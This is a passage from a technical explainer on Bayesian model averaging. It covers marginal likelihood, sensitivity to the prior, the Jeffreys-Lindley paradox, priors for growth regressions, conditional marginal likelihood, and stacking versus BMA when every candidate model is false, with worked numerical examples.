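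This does no harm here because the two forecasts are identical. The same arithmetic does harm when the model that predicted worse early on has since become the better forecaster, so that the models' learning curves have crossed. One remedy statisticians have proposed is the conditional marginal likelihood, which leaves out the early terms.

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) argue in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that a badly chosen prior is only part of the problem. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model with its prior would have generated the data, whereas a forecaster wants to know how probable new data are under the trained model. They accept that the marginal likelihood is right for testing fixed hypotheses, and give the example of Mercury's orbit. In the early twentieth century, the orbit's irregularities might have been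 explained by an undiscovered planet, orbital debris, a change to Newton's law or general relativity. General relativity allowed few other orbits, so it gave the observed one a high probability and had a much higher marginal likelihood than its rivals. That comparison rightly depends on what each theory predicted before the data were used, but a forecaster choosing between two regressions usually doesn't care what they predicted before training.

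### Fit minus learning

The two readings of the marginal likelihood meet in an identity that Lotfi and colleagues use to explain its limits. Bayes' theorem, rearranged, holds for every value of θ:

log p(y | M) = log p(y | θ, M) − log [p(θ | y, M) / p(θ | M)].

The left-hand side does not depend on θ, so averaging both sides over the posterior leaves it unchanged:

log p(y | M) = average posterior log-likelihood − KL(posterior, prior).

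The first term on the right is in-sample fit averaged over the posterior, rather than taken at the best-fitting value of θ. The second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior, which measures how much the data changed the distribution of θ. For model B and the ten tosses, the average log-likelihood is −6.55 and the divergence is 0.64, giving −7.19, the log of 1/1320. Model A has no parameter to estimate, so its divergence is zero and its total is −6.93. B's average fit is better by 0.38, but subtracting its divergence of 0.64 makes its total lower than A's.

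Critics are right that the marginal likelihood contains in-sample fit, but fit is only one term. Subtracting the divergence from it gives the total score of a series of genuine forecasts. However, the divergence reflects how much a model had to learn, which is a poor guide to how well it will forecast now that it has learned it. In the example with 1,000 tosses, the divergence accounts for about 2.7 of the 3.2 log units by which B trails A. The other 0.5 comes from B's lower average log-likelihood, because B still gives some probability to biases slightly above or below 0.5.

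Lotfi and colleagues also note that the fit term averages the log scores of individual parameter values, while a Bayesian forecast averages their predictions before being scored. In a neural network, very different parameter values can fit the training data equally well, and combining their predictions often improves the forecast. A prior that allowed only one of these solutions could have the same marginal likelihood as a prior that allowed them all. The chain rule partly answers this, because each forecast in the record is itself an average over the posterior at that stage. The total therefore includes any benefit that averaging brought to those past forecasts, but not a benefit that appears only on new data.

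### Overfitting the marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is a genuine forecasting record only if the analyst fixed the model and its prior without looking at the data. Suppose an analyst sees the ten tosses and then proposes model C, in which the bias is exactly 0.7. C has no free parameter, so its divergence is zero and its marginal likelihood is 0.00222, the same as B's maximised likelihood and more than twice A's marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues note that the likelihood of one model can always serve as the marginal likelihood of another.

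An even worse model would give probability 1 to the exact sequence that occurred, so its marginal likelihood would be 1, the highest possible. But before the first toss there were 1,024 such models, one for each sequence, and no reason to pick this one. If the analyst had included them all with equal prior probabilities, their average marginal likelihood would have been 1/1024, the same as that of a fair coin. This average accounts for the search over models, unlike the marginal likelihood of a model chosen after the tosses.

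Analysts often choose a prior by maximising the marginal likelihood, a method known as empirical Bayes. Mattei reports very good results with it in linear regression and principal component analysis, and notes that it can be seen as an approximation to putting a further prior on the settings being tuned. Empirical Bayes is also the standard way to tune a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over curves that statisticians use for flexible regression. Lotfi and colleagues say it works much better for this than standard cross-validation.

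Lotfi and colleagues then showed how the method can fail with a Gaussian process. This model has a mean function, the curve expected before seeing any data, and a covariance function, which controls how smooth the curves are and how far they stray from the mean. The mean is usually kept constant, but Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with a small neural network and chose its parameters to maximise the marginal likelihood. The learned mean overfitted the training data, and predictions outside the range of those data were poor and overconfident.

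The formula for the log marginal likelihood of a Gaussian process explains why nothing prevented this:

log p(y) = −½ (y − m)ᵀ K⁻¹ (y − m) − ½ log det K − (n/2) log 2π.

Here m contains the values of the mean function at the data points, and K is the covariance matrix of the observations, including noise. The complexity penalty is the term with det K, and m doesn't appear in it. A more flexible mean can therefore bring the first term closer to zero without increasing the penalty. If the analyst also tunes the covariance, the small residuals lead to a smaller K, which makes the forecasts too confident.

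In a 2017 paper, Iwata and Ghahramani had proposed a similar model, with a neural network as the mean, and argued that its Bayesian basis "can help alleviate overfitting". That would be reasonable to expect if the network's parameters had a prior and the analyst averaged over them. BMA with a fixed list of models avoids overfitting in the same way, but an analyst who keeps revising the list to raise the marginal likelihoods brings it back. David MacKay recommended something close to this when he suggested looking for new model structures with higher marginal likelihoods if the marginal likelihood was a poor guide to performance on new data. Lotfi and colleagues agree that such a mismatch is a reason to rethink the models, but warn that MacKay's advice could easily lead to overfitting.

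## How can the prior change the weights but not the forecasts?

An analyst who fixes the models and priors before seeing the data avoids that kind of overfitting, but the weights still depend on the priors. Two analysts can use priors of different widths for the same model, get nearly the same forecast from it after 100 observations, and still give it very different weights.

### One unknown mean

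Suppose 100 observations come from a normal distribution with a variance of 1, and their average is 0.3. Model 0 fixes the true mean at 0. Model 1 estimates the mean, using a normal prior centred on 0 with standard deviation τ. The two models describe the scatter of the observations around their average in the same way, so the Bayes factor depends only on the average itself. Under model 0, the average has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/100. Under model 1, the true mean varies too, which raises the variance to τ² + 1/100. Dividing model 1's density at 0.3 by model 0's and taking the logarithm gives

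log Bayes factor for model 1 = −½ log(1 + 100τ²) + 4.5 × 100τ²/(1 + 100τ²).

The first term is the penalty for a wide prior, and it can grow without limit. The second term reflects model 1's better fit and cannot exceed 4.5, which is half of 3² because the observed average is three standard errors from 0.

Given the data, model 1's forecast for the next observation has a mean of 0.3 × 100τ²/(1 + 100τ²). The weights in this table are based on equal prior odds.

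| τ | Mean of model 1's forecast | Bayes factor for model 1 | Weight of model 1 | Mean of the BMA forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.150 | 6.7 | 0.87 | 0.131 |
| 1 | 0.297 | 8.6 | 0.90 | 0.266 |
| 10 | 0.300 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.142 |
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.025 |

A narrow prior pulls model 1's forecast towards 0. As τ increases from 1, the forecast hardly changes, but the model's weight falls from 0.90 to 0.08, which lowers the combined forecast. If the true mean is 0.3, BMA loses about 0.0005 per observation in expected log score with τ = 1, and about 0.038 with τ = 100.

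The chain rule shows that most of the drop in model 1's log marginal likelihood comes from its first forecast, made before any data. With τ = 100, this forecast covers values from about −200 to 200. If the first observation was 0.3, its forecast density was 69 times lower than with τ = 1, which accounts for 4.24 of the 4.56 log units between the two marginal likelihoods. Within a few observations, the two versions of model 1 forecast almost alike, so later observations don't make up the difference.

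Steel describes the same contrast as typical of BMA, with weights that are sensitive to the prior and estimates within each model that are usually much more robust. The Bayes factor also remains sensitive as the sample grows. In this example, raising τ from 1 to 100 divides it by about 100 whether there are 100 observations or a million. More data can still raise model 1's weight, because the gain in fit grows with the sample when the true mean is not 0. With τ = 100 and an average that stays at 0.3, model 1 would have a weight of 0.85 after 200 observations and more than 0.999 after 400.

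A prior standard deviation of 100 is an extreme choice for data with a variance of 1, and sensible priors give more similar weights. Lovric (2025), in *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox*, takes 50 observations whose average is two standard errors from 0. An analyst with τ = 0.8 gets a Bayes factor of 0.83 for model 0, and one with τ = 1.5 gets 1.47. The first result favours model 1 and the second favours model 0, but model 1's weight only falls from 0.55 to 0.40.

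Lovric also derived the value of τ at which the evidence changes sides. If the average is z standard errors from 0, with z greater than 1, the Bayes factor equals 1 when nτ² = k and

(1 + k) log(1 + k) = z²k.

For the example with 100 observations and z = 3, this gives τ = 9.00. When z is 2 or more, the solution is close to τ = e^(z²/2)/√n, which grows rapidly with z. At z = 4, the analyst would need a τ of about 298 to reverse the conclusion.

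### The Jeffreys-Lindley paradox

The reversal, which Lovric presents as a new paradox within Bayesian statistics, is closely related to one that Dennis Lindley published in 1957. Lindley noted that Jeffreys had already described the facts in 1939. Lindley kept the number of standard errors fixed and let the sample grow. For example, if the average of 16,818 observations is 1.96 standard errors from 0, a conventional test rejects a mean of 0 at the 5% level, but with τ = 1 and equal prior odds, model 0 has a posterior probability of 95%.

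Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, points out that the same formula can also be read with the data fixed and the prior widening. The two readings are mathematically equivalent, because for a given z the Bayes factor depends only on nτ², but the second matters more to a forecaster. In Lindley's version, the average of the 16,818 observations is only 0.015, so even if that is the true mean, forecasting with model 0 lowers the log score by about 0.0001 per observation. In the version with a widening prior, the average stays at 0.3 and the reduction is 0.045.

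Robert also doubts that Lindley's version is of much statistical interest. If the true mean is not 0, z grows with the sample size, and the Bayes factor eventually favours model 1. A wide prior is the more practical worry, since an analyst can adopt one by accepting a default.

The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. *Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) studies a prior that gives equal probability to every order of magnitude of the mean between two limits, a and b. For a fixed z, the Bayes factor stays the same as the sample grows, until the estimated mean is so small that it approaches the lower limit. Widening this prior also changes the Bayes factor less, because the prior's density is inversely proportional to log(b/a). Raising b/a from 100 to 10,000 only halves the density.

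### Priors that do not add up to one

Some analysts go further and use a flat prior over the whole number line, hoping to keep it from influencing the results. This prior is improper, meaning its total probability is infinite. Its density is a constant c, and no value of c makes the total equal one.

This usually does no harm to estimation, because c appears in both the numerator and the denominator of Bayes' theorem and cancels. Model 1 then forecasts the next observation with a mean of exactly 0.3, whatever the value of c. But the weights depend on c, because model 1's marginal likelihood contains it and model 0's has no such constant to cancel it. The Bayes factor for model 1 in the example is therefore 22.6 × c. Model 1 would have a weight of 0.96 with c = 1 and 0.02 with c = 0.001, and the data cannot determine which value of c is right.

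Steel notes an exception for parameters that all the models share, such as the intercept and error variance in a set of regressions. For these parameters, the same constant multiplies every marginal likelihood, so it cancels in the ratios. Parameters that only some models have need proper priors, and making those priors extremely wide brings back the problem in the last row of the table.

### More coefficients, larger penalties

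In a model with several uncertain coefficients, each one adds a penalty. Fong and Holmes showed this in the polynomial regression mentioned earlier. They simulated 100 observations from a straight line with intercept 1 and slope 0.5, plus noise with a variance of 1. The candidate models were a constant, a straight line and a quadratic. They kept the same prior on the intercept and varied the prior variance of the other coefficients. The weights below follow from their marginal likelihoods, with equal prior model probabilities.

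| Prior variance | Log marginal likelihood, degrees 0, 1 and 2 | BMA weights, degrees 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −158.82, −155.57, −156.12 | 0.02, 0.62, 0.36 |
| 1 | −158.82, −156.26, −157.80 | 0.06, 0.77, 0.17 |
| 10,000 | −158.82, −160.81, −166.93 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.0003 |

Raising the prior variance from 1 to 10,000 multiplies the prior's standard deviation by 100. This should lower a model's log marginal likelihood by about log 100, or 4.61, for each coefficient with that prior. The actual drop is 4.55 for the straight line and 9.13 for the quadratic. The constant model has no such coefficient, so its log marginal likelihood doesn't change, and it gets the largest weight even though it is the wrong model.

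### Priors in growth regressions

Economists who study why some countries grow faster than others have dozens of possible explanations and fewer than a hundred countries to test them on. Fernandez, Ley and Steel (2001), in *Model uncertainty in cross-country growth regressions*, applied BMA to this problem and found that the posterior probability was spread widely among the models. Their 41 candidate predictors allow about 2.2 trillion regressions, too many to choose a prior for each by hand.

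The usual solution is Zellner's g-prior, which sets the priors for all the regressions with a single number. For coefficients β, predictors Z and error variance σ², it is

β ~ N(0, gσ²(ZᵀZ)⁻¹).

The prior covariance is g times the sampling covariance of the least-squares estimates. (Some papers write 1/g for the same quantity.) The posterior mean of each coefficient is its least-squares estimate multiplied by g/(1 + g). Steel gives the marginal likelihood of a regression with k predictors as

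p(y | M) ∝ (1 + g)^((n−1−k)/2) × [1 + g(1 − R²)]^(−(n−1)/2).

If two regressions fit equally well, each extra predictor therefore divides the marginal likelihood by √(1 + g).

Two common choices are g = n, which gives the prior about as much information as one observation, and g = K², where K is the number of candidate predictors. In a dataset with 88 countries and 67 candidates, these are 88 and 4,489. The posterior means are 98.9% of the least-squares estimates when g is 88 and 99.98% when it is 4,489, so a given regression makes almost the same point forecasts with either choice. But the penalty for each extra predictor is about 7 times as large with the higher g, and these penalties multiply, so the penalty for five extra predictors is about 18,000 times as large.

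The analyst also needs prior probabilities for the models. Giving every model the same probability is equivalent to including each predictor with probability ½. With 67 candidates, this implies an expected 33.5 predictors, give or take about 4, because most of the possible combinations are of medium size. Equal probabilities also favour any explanation that appears on the list in several near-identical versions. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the inclusion probability as unknown and give it its own prior, which allows a much wider range of model sizes.

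In *On the Effect of Prior Assumptions in Bayesian Model Averaging*, Ley and Steel (2008) tried eight combinations of these choices on three growth datasets. They also split each dataset at random 100 times, each time estimating the models on 85% of the countries and forecasting growth in the rest. The results for the 67-predictor dataset are below, with log scores averaged over the splits. Higher scores are better.

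| Inclusion probability | Expected number of predictors | g | Weight of the top model | Predictors in the top model | BMA's mean log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 7 | n | 6.63% | 6 | −1.78 |
| Fixed | 7 | K² | 37.72% | 2 | −1.75 |
| Unknown | 7 | n | 5.74% | 2 | −1.78 |
| Unknown | 7 | K² | 66.42% | 2 | −1.75 |
| Fixed | 33.5 | n | 1.43% | 13 | −2.18 |
| Fixed | 33.5 | K² | 6.58% | 6 | −1.81 |
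| Unknown | 33.5 | n | 5.22% | 6 | −1.79 |
| Unknown | 33.5 | K² | 63.64% | 2 | −1.74 |

The model with a weight of 66% uses only malaria prevalence and an indicator for East Asia. When Ley and Steel gave all models equal prior probabilities, its weight was below 0.25%. Yet the average accuracy of the combined forecasts changed little, with log scores between −1.74 and −1.81 for seven of the eight combinations. This is probably because many of the regressions forecast about equally well, unlike the two models in the normal-mean example.

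The remaining combination, g = n with equal model probabilities, did much worse. A regression with no predictors averaged −2.08 and beat BMA with this prior in 51 of the 100 splits. Ley and Steel advise strongly against this prior, although both of its parts are among the most common defaults. They recommend g = K² with an unknown inclusion probability, because the assumed number of predictors then has almost no effect.

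Eicher, Papageorgiou and Raftery (2011), in *Default Priors and Predictive Performance in Bayesian Model Averaging*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared 12 coefficient priors on the data with 41 predictors and 72 countries. When all models had equal prior probability, between 7 and 22 predictors had more than a 50% chance of belonging in the model, depending on the coefficient prior. The prior that gave 22 carried as much information as one observation. It also gave the best forecasts of held-out countries by squared error and by a second score that is less sensitive to outliers. Several other priors had better log scores, but Eicher and colleagues discounted that result because of outliers in the data.

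Part of the disagreement comes from where the prior is centred. Eicher and colleagues centred their preferred prior on the maximum-likelihood estimates, so it used the data twice. The version centred on 0, which Ley and Steel tested, did worse on all three measures. Discounting the log score is defensible for a dataset with extreme values, but BMA's optimality theorem applies to that score. Neither study establishes a safe default for other data.

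Two earlier studies of growth used very different priors and found similar predictors important, which made the weights look more robust than they are. Eicher and colleagues explained why this was a coincidence. One study used a wide coefficient prior with equal model probabilities, and the other used a narrower coefficient prior with an expected model size of 7. Multiplying the prior standard deviation of the coefficients by some factor has about the same effect as dividing the prior odds of including another predictor by that factor. For 72 countries and 41 predictors, the two priors match almost exactly when the expected model size is 7.03.

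A large fixed g can also concentrate the weight on very few models, which Feldkircher and Zeugner (2009), in *Benchmark Priors Revisited*, call the "supermodel effect". It arises even among models of equal size. With 88 countries, the marginal likelihood formula implies that a regression with an R² of 0.75 has 3.4 times the weight of an equally large one with an R² of 0.74 if g is 10, and 5.5 times if g is 4,489. They propose a hyper-g prior, in which g is unknown and inferred from the data. When the data are noisy, this prior shrinks the coefficients more and spreads the weights more evenly.

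Later work by Feldkircher and Zeugner suggests that a flexible prior makes the results more stable. Other economists had found that the importance of growth predictors varied enormously between successive revisions of the international income data. In *The impact of data revisions on the robustness of growth determinants*, Feldkircher and Zeugner (2012) traced much of this variation to how those economists had set up BMA. Comparing the same countries across revisions reduced the variation, and a flexible prior removed much of the rest.

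### Training the models before scoring them

One solution is to tune the prior to the data by maximising the marginal likelihood. In the normal-mean example, the maximum is at τ = 0.28, where model 1 has a weight of 0.95 and a forecast mean of 0.267. Lotfi and colleagues warn that this method tends to make priors too narrow when data are scarce. If the best parameter values are far from 0 and some moderately good ones are close to it, a prior wide enough to include the best values also covers many that fit terribly. The marginal likelihood is then higher for a narrower prior, and the forecasts suffer. With more data, the evidence for the best values becomes strong enough to remove this bias.

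Other remedies keep the prior but stop counting the forecasts that depend on it most. James Berger and Luis Pericchi proposed the intrinsic Bayes factor in 1996, mainly to make improper priors usable. The analyst sets aside a training sample just large enough to turn the improper prior into a proper posterior, then uses that posterior as the prior when calculating the Bayes factor from the remaining data. Because the choice of training sample is arbitrary, the analyst averages the result over many such samples.

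In the normal-mean example, a single observation is enough. If it has the value yₗ, the constant c cancels and the log Bayes factor for model 1 from the other 99 is

−½ log 100 + 4.5 − yₗ²/2.

Averaging this over all 100 choices, with a sample variance of 1, gives 1.66. The Bayes factor is therefore about 5.2, and model 1 has a weight of 0.84.

The conditional marginal likelihood applies the same idea to any prior and to larger training samples. In the form that Lotfi and colleagues use, it drops the first m − 1 terms of the chain rule:

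log p(yₘ, …, yₙ | y₁, …, yₘ₋₁, M) = Σᵢ₌ₘⁿ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, M).

This is the log marginal likelihood of all the data minus that of the training data. It is also easier to estimate by simulation, because parameter values drawn from the posterior given the training data usually fit the remaining data far better than values drawn from the prior.

When the observations have no natural order, Fong and Holmes average the result over every possible training set of a given size. In the normal-mean example, this gives model 1 the following weights.

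| Training observations | τ = 1 | τ = 10 | τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 90 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

One training observation removes most of the disagreement, and ten remove nearly all of it. But with 90, only ten observations are left for comparing the models. That is too few to distinguish a mean of 0.3 from a mean of 0, so the weights move back towards equality. The analyst has to leave out enough early forecasts to make the prior unimportant while keeping enough later ones to tell the models apart.

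Fong and Holmes suggest training on 10% of the data, on 50%, or on the smaller of 10% and ten observations per parameter. They say the right choice depends on the situation. In their polynomial experiment, the straight line had the highest score for every prior variance and training size they tried. With a prior variance of 10,000 and half the data used for training, the scores, rescaled to 100 observations, were −153.21 for the constant, −149.68 for the straight line and −150.08 for the quadratic.

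These methods have drawbacks. Averaging over training sets can require fitting each model many times. The original intrinsic Bayes factor doesn't work when a model has far more parameters than there are observations. The averaged score also depends on how much data the analyst sets aside, so it loses part of the coherence that Fong and Holmes proved for the marginal likelihood. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that an analyst who tunes a model to raise its conditional marginal likelihood can still overfit the data being scored.

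### Is the sensitivity a defect?

Lotfi and colleagues use the conditional marginal likelihood, but not for the usual reason, which is that the marginal likelihood is sensitive to the prior. They do not consider this sensitivity a fault, because if two priors lead to different predictions, a test of those predictions should give different results.

Robert defends the Jeffreys-Lindley result on similar grounds. As the prior for model 1 widens, the probability it gives to any region compatible with the data shrinks towards zero. In Robert's view, someone who is completely undecided about the mean has no basis for preferring model 1 to a model that fixes the mean at 0.

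The normal-mean example supports them if the analyst intends the prior literally. In a million problems, half would then have a true mean of exactly 0, and half would have true means drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100. After 100 observations, an average between 0.29 and 0.31 would occur in about 450 of the first half million problems and about 40 of the second. A weight of 0.08 for model 1 is then correct, and the BMA forecast of 0.025 is the best available.

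Few analysts who set τ to 100 have such a population in mind. They usually want a prior that won't influence the estimate, and τ = 100 works well for that. But it also implies a 99% chance that the mean is more than 1 away from 0, which the analyst probably doesn't believe. The marginal likelihood penalises model 1 when this prediction fails. An analyst who can't defend the prior as a prediction has no good reason to use the resulting weight, and would do better to train the models first.

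## What do the weights do when no candidate model is true?

Training the models before scoring them deals with carelessly chosen priors, but not with false models. When every candidate is false, the BMA weights still usually concentrate on one model as the data accumulate, even if a mixture of several would forecast much better.

### How a small difference grows

The effect is easiest to see with models that have no parameters to estimate, because priors on parameters and slow learning then play no part. If two such models start with equal probabilities, their log posterior odds are the sum of the differences between their log scores:

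log [p(M₁ | y) / p(M₂ | y)] = Σᵢ [log p(yᵢ | M₁) − log p(yᵢ | M₂)].

Suppose the observations are independent draws from a true distribution p, and the models' Kullback-Leibler divergences from p are D₁ and D₂. These are expected losses in log score, so each observation adds D₂ − D₁ on average, and

expected log odds after n observations = n(D₂ − D₁).

The odds therefore tend to grow exponentially with n. Unequal prior probabilities only add a constant to the log odds. For models with free parameters, D is the divergence at the best-fitting parameter values. Any difference in D eventually outweighs the penalty for extra parameters.

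This is how BMA finds the true model when it is among the candidates, since a true model has a divergence of zero. The arithmetic is the same when both models are false. Yao (2019) notes in *Bayesian Aggregation* that in this case BMA eventually gives all the weight to the closest model, however close the others are.

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with data from N(3.4, 1), a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1. The eight candidates are N(1, 1), N(2, 1) and so on up to N(8, 1). The divergence between two normal distributions with variance 1 is half the squared distance between their means, so it is 0.08 for N(3, 1), 0.18 for N(4, 1) and at least 0.98 for the rest. The log odds for N(3, 1) against N(4, 1) are n(3.5 − ȳ), where ȳ is the average of the data. Their expected value grows by 0.1 per observation and reaches 10 after 100 observations, which corresponds to odds of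 about 22,000 to 1. From then on, a forecaster who uses the BMA weights is in effect using N(3, 1), and loses 0.08 per observation compared with the true distribution, however much more data there is.

In some problems the weights don't settle on the closest model. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2017) fitted regressions that assume equal noise in every observation to data in which the noise varied. As the sample grew, the posterior moved to worse and worse models with ever more parameters.

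### Why a mixture forecasts better

N(3, 1) is centred too low and N(4, 1) too high, so their errors partly cancel. The best linear pool of the eight candidates gives a weight of about 0.62 to N(3, 1) and 0.38 to N(4, 1). Its divergence from the true distribution is 0.011, about a seventh of the divergence of N(3, 1) alone. The divergence can't reach zero, because a mixture of these two distributions is slightly wider than the true one.

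If the next observation is 5, the pool's density there is 0.126, compared with 0.054 for N(3, 1), and the pool scores 0.84 higher. If it is 2, the densities are 0.171 and 0.242, and the pool scores 0.35 lower. The pool's density is at least 62% of that of N(3, 1) everywhere, so the pool can score at most 0.48 (−log 0.62) lower, but there is no such limit on how much higher it can score.

If one model has all the weight, moving a small share ε to a second model changes the log score by log(1 − ε + εr), or about ε(r − 1), where r is the ratio of the second model's density to the first's at the value that occurs. The move therefore improves the expected score whenever the average of r is above 1. Geweke and Amisano (2009) showed that the best pool of the two models leaves out the second only if this average is 1 or less.

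The BMA weights depend on the average of log r instead. For N(4, 1) against N(3, 1), the average of log r is −0.1, so BMA eventually drops N(4, 1). But the average of r is 1.49, so the best pool includes N(4, 1). If N(3, 1) were the true distribution, the average of r would be exactly 1, and adding another model could not help.

Geweke and Amisano also conclude that if two models, neither a special case of the other, have about the same log score over a long record, then neither is true, because a true model would have built up a higher score.

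Stacking chooses the pool's weights by their score on held-out data. In 500 simulations of the N(3.4, 1) example, Yao and colleagues found that stacking had a higher average log score than BMA except in extremely small samples.

### Adding copies of a model

Yao and colleagues then kept the sample at 15 observations and added more and more copies of N(4, 1) to the list. The copies made no new mixtures available, so the stacked forecast stayed the same apart from small numerical errors. BMA gave each copy its own prior probability, so the total weight on N(4, 1) rose and the forecasts got worse.

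Suppose the 15 observations average 3.4. The odds for N(3, 1) against a single N(4, 1) are e^1.5, or 4.5 to 1, which gives N(3, 1) a weight of 0.82. With three copies of N(4, 1), the weight of N(3, 1) would be 0.60, coincidentally close to its weight in the best pool. With ten copies it would be 0.31. Ten copies shift the log odds by log 10, or 2.3, as much as 23 observations do on average. With enough data the copies no longer matter, because the weight goes to N(3, 1) regardless.

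The remedy for exact copies is to divide one model's prior probability among them. Real lists contain near-copies, such as regressions with almost the same predictors. For these, Yao cites the statistician Edward George's "dilution priors", which give less prior weight to models that resemble each other. Stacking doesn't need this correction, but copies can badly affect weights based on information criteria such as the AIC.

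### A weak model that covers rare events

N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) are almost equally good, but a clearly worse model can also improve forecasts a great deal when combined with a better one. Geweke and Amisano give an example in *Prediction with Misspecified Models*. Both models have a fixed density, which the data do not change. The stronger model predicts well most of the time, but gives a probability of less than 0.001 to an event that happens about 5% of the time. The weaker model allows for that event, but also gives a probability of 0.25 to outcomes that almost never occur.

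| Forecast | Weight of the weaker model | Expected log score, 100 observations |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 1 | −307.5 |
| Stronger model alone | 0 | −269.1 |
| Best pool | 0.092 | −230.3 |
| True distribution | – | −225.3 |

After 100 observations, BMA gives the weaker model a weight of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, so its forecast is effectively the stronger model's. The best pool recovers 38.8 of the 43.8 log units between the stronger model and the truth. The pool's density is everywhere at least 90.8% of the stronger model's, so including the weaker model lowers the score by at most 0.097 on each ordinary observation. When the rare event happens, the stronger model's score is extremely low, and the pool avoids most of that loss.

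Under BMA, the weaker model's weight falls quickly. The expected difference in log score is 0.384 per observation, so after ten observations the weight would typically be about 0.02. In most samples of that size, the rare event would have happened once or not at all.

According to Yao, a model in general has a positive weight in the best pool if it beats all the others on some part of the data, however poor it is elsewhere. When the models' forecasts differ sharply, a model's weight is roughly the probability that it will forecast a given observation best. A model with a poor total score may therefore still be worth keeping.

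### Averaging as a way of choosing

The Bayesian calculation is correct, but Minka (2002) argued in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination* that BMA solves a different problem from the one most forecasters have in mind. It assumes that exactly one of the models generated all the data, and the weights express uncertainty about which one, which Minka calls "soft model selection". As the data accumulate, that uncertainty disappears and all the weight goes to a single model.

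Minka was responding to Pedro Domingos, who had compared BMA with other ways of combining models on benchmark datasets and found that BMA did worst. Minka's counterexample has three overlapping circles. A point belongs to class "o" if it lies inside at least two of them, and each hypothesis says the class is the inside of one circle. A majority vote of the three hypotheses classifies every point correctly. As the training set grows, BMA shifts its weight to the circle with the slightly lower error rate, so it becomes less accurate. Minka notes that this eventually happens even if the error rates are 20% and 19.99%.

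BMA corresponds to taking one coin from a drawer of biased coins and using it for every toss, while a linear pool corresponds to taking a new coin before each toss. Reichelt, Ong and Rainforth (2024) make the same distinction in *Beyond Bayesian Model Averaging over Paths in Probabilistic Programs with Stochastic Support*. A BMA weight is the probability that a model generated the existing data, while a stacking weight estimates the probability that the next data point will come from that model. They also show that some statistical software applies BMA without the user asking for it, because if a program chooses at random between several model structures, its ordinary posterior is a BMA over those structures.

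Averaging can still help while the weights remain spread across several models. Yao and colleagues simulated data that depended on 15 predictors, then combined 15 regressions that each used only one of them. Bayesian model averaging (BMA) gave better forecasts than any method that picked a single regression, but its advantage vanished as the sample grew.

Minka's solution is to keep the Bayesian method and change the hypotheses. If the analyst assumes that some combination of the models generated the data, and applies BMA to the possible combinations, the weights in the circle example converge to the equal vote. This diagnosis seems right, because BMA can only find a good mixture if mixtures are among the candidates.

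### Two equally wrong models

If two models are equally far from the truth, the expected log odds stay at zero, but the weights usually go to 0 or 1 instead of staying near one half. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, show this with a fair coin and two models that set the probability of heads at 0.4 and 0.6.

Each head moves the log odds by 0.41 towards the 0.6 model, and each tail moves them by 0.41 the other way. The log odds therefore follow a random walk with a standard deviation of 0.41 × √n, which is 12.8 after 1,000 tosses. A weight is between 0.01 and 0.99 only while the log odds are within 4.6 of zero. The chance of this falls from 27% after 1,000 tosses to 9% after 10,000 and 0.9% after a million. Otherwise, BMA gives one model more than 99% of the weight, although the two models are equally wrong.

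An equal mixture of the two models forecasts heads with probability 0.5, which is the true probability. BMA starts with equal weights if the prior probabilities are equal, but then moves away from them. Once nearly all the weight is on either model, BMA loses 0.020 per toss.

Models are rarely exactly equally wrong, but when the difference is small, the weights behave similarly over a wide range of sample sizes. Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". They replaced the 0.4 model with one at 0.42, which is closer to the truth than 0.6. After 1,000 tosses, the worse model still has a weight above 0.99 in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of this is above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

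The problem doesn't arise when both models are wrong in the same direction. If the candidates are 0.4 and 0.42, the log odds for the better model grow by 0.0074 per toss on average, the same as when the candidates are 0.42 and 0.6. But the standard deviation per toss is only 0.041, compared with 0.36, because the two forecasts are similar. After 1,000 tosses, the expected log odds are 7.4 for both pairs, with a standard deviation of 1.3 for the first pair and 11.5 for the second.

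N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) are also wrong in opposite directions. Their log odds after n observations have a mean of 0.1n and a standard deviation of √n. The table compares only these two models.

| Observations | Mean log odds for N(3, 1) | Standard deviation | Chance of odds above 99 to 1 for N(3, 1) | Chance of odds above 99 to 1 for N(4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 | 13% | 4% |
| 30 | 3 | 5.5 | 39% | 8% |
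| 100 | 10 | 10 | 71% | 7% |
| 300 | 30 | 17.3 | 93% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 31.6 | 99.9% | 0.05% |

Yang and Zhu also describe a milder case, in which the models make the same forecasts once fitted to enough data. Suppose the data come from N(0, 1), and one model allows only negative means while the other allows only positive ones. Even in a very large dataset, the weight of either model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. This is a problem for testing whether the mean is negative, but it hardly matters for forecasting, because both models end up forecasting N(0, 1).

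Yang and Zhu were trying to explain a problem in biology, where researchers use posterior probabilities to choose between evolutionary trees. The first such calculation gave one tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999 from only 739 sites in their DNA. Later analyses often gave near-certain support to trees that contradicted each other. In one of Yang and Zhu's simulations, the analysis wrongly assumed that every site evolves at the same rate. Wrong trees had a posterior probability above 99% in 3.8% of datasets with 1,000 sites and in 16.6% of datasets with 10,000 sites.

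One could blame the user for leaving the true model off the list, since adding a fair coin to the candidates would solve the coin problem. Yang and Zhu accept that this position may be legitimate, but they point out that biologists have spent three decades developing richer models of evolution, and that such extreme sensitivity to the model is undesirable in any method. Their objection is stronger in forecasting, because forecasters often have no realistic way to write down the missing model.

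### Unstable probabilities in published studies

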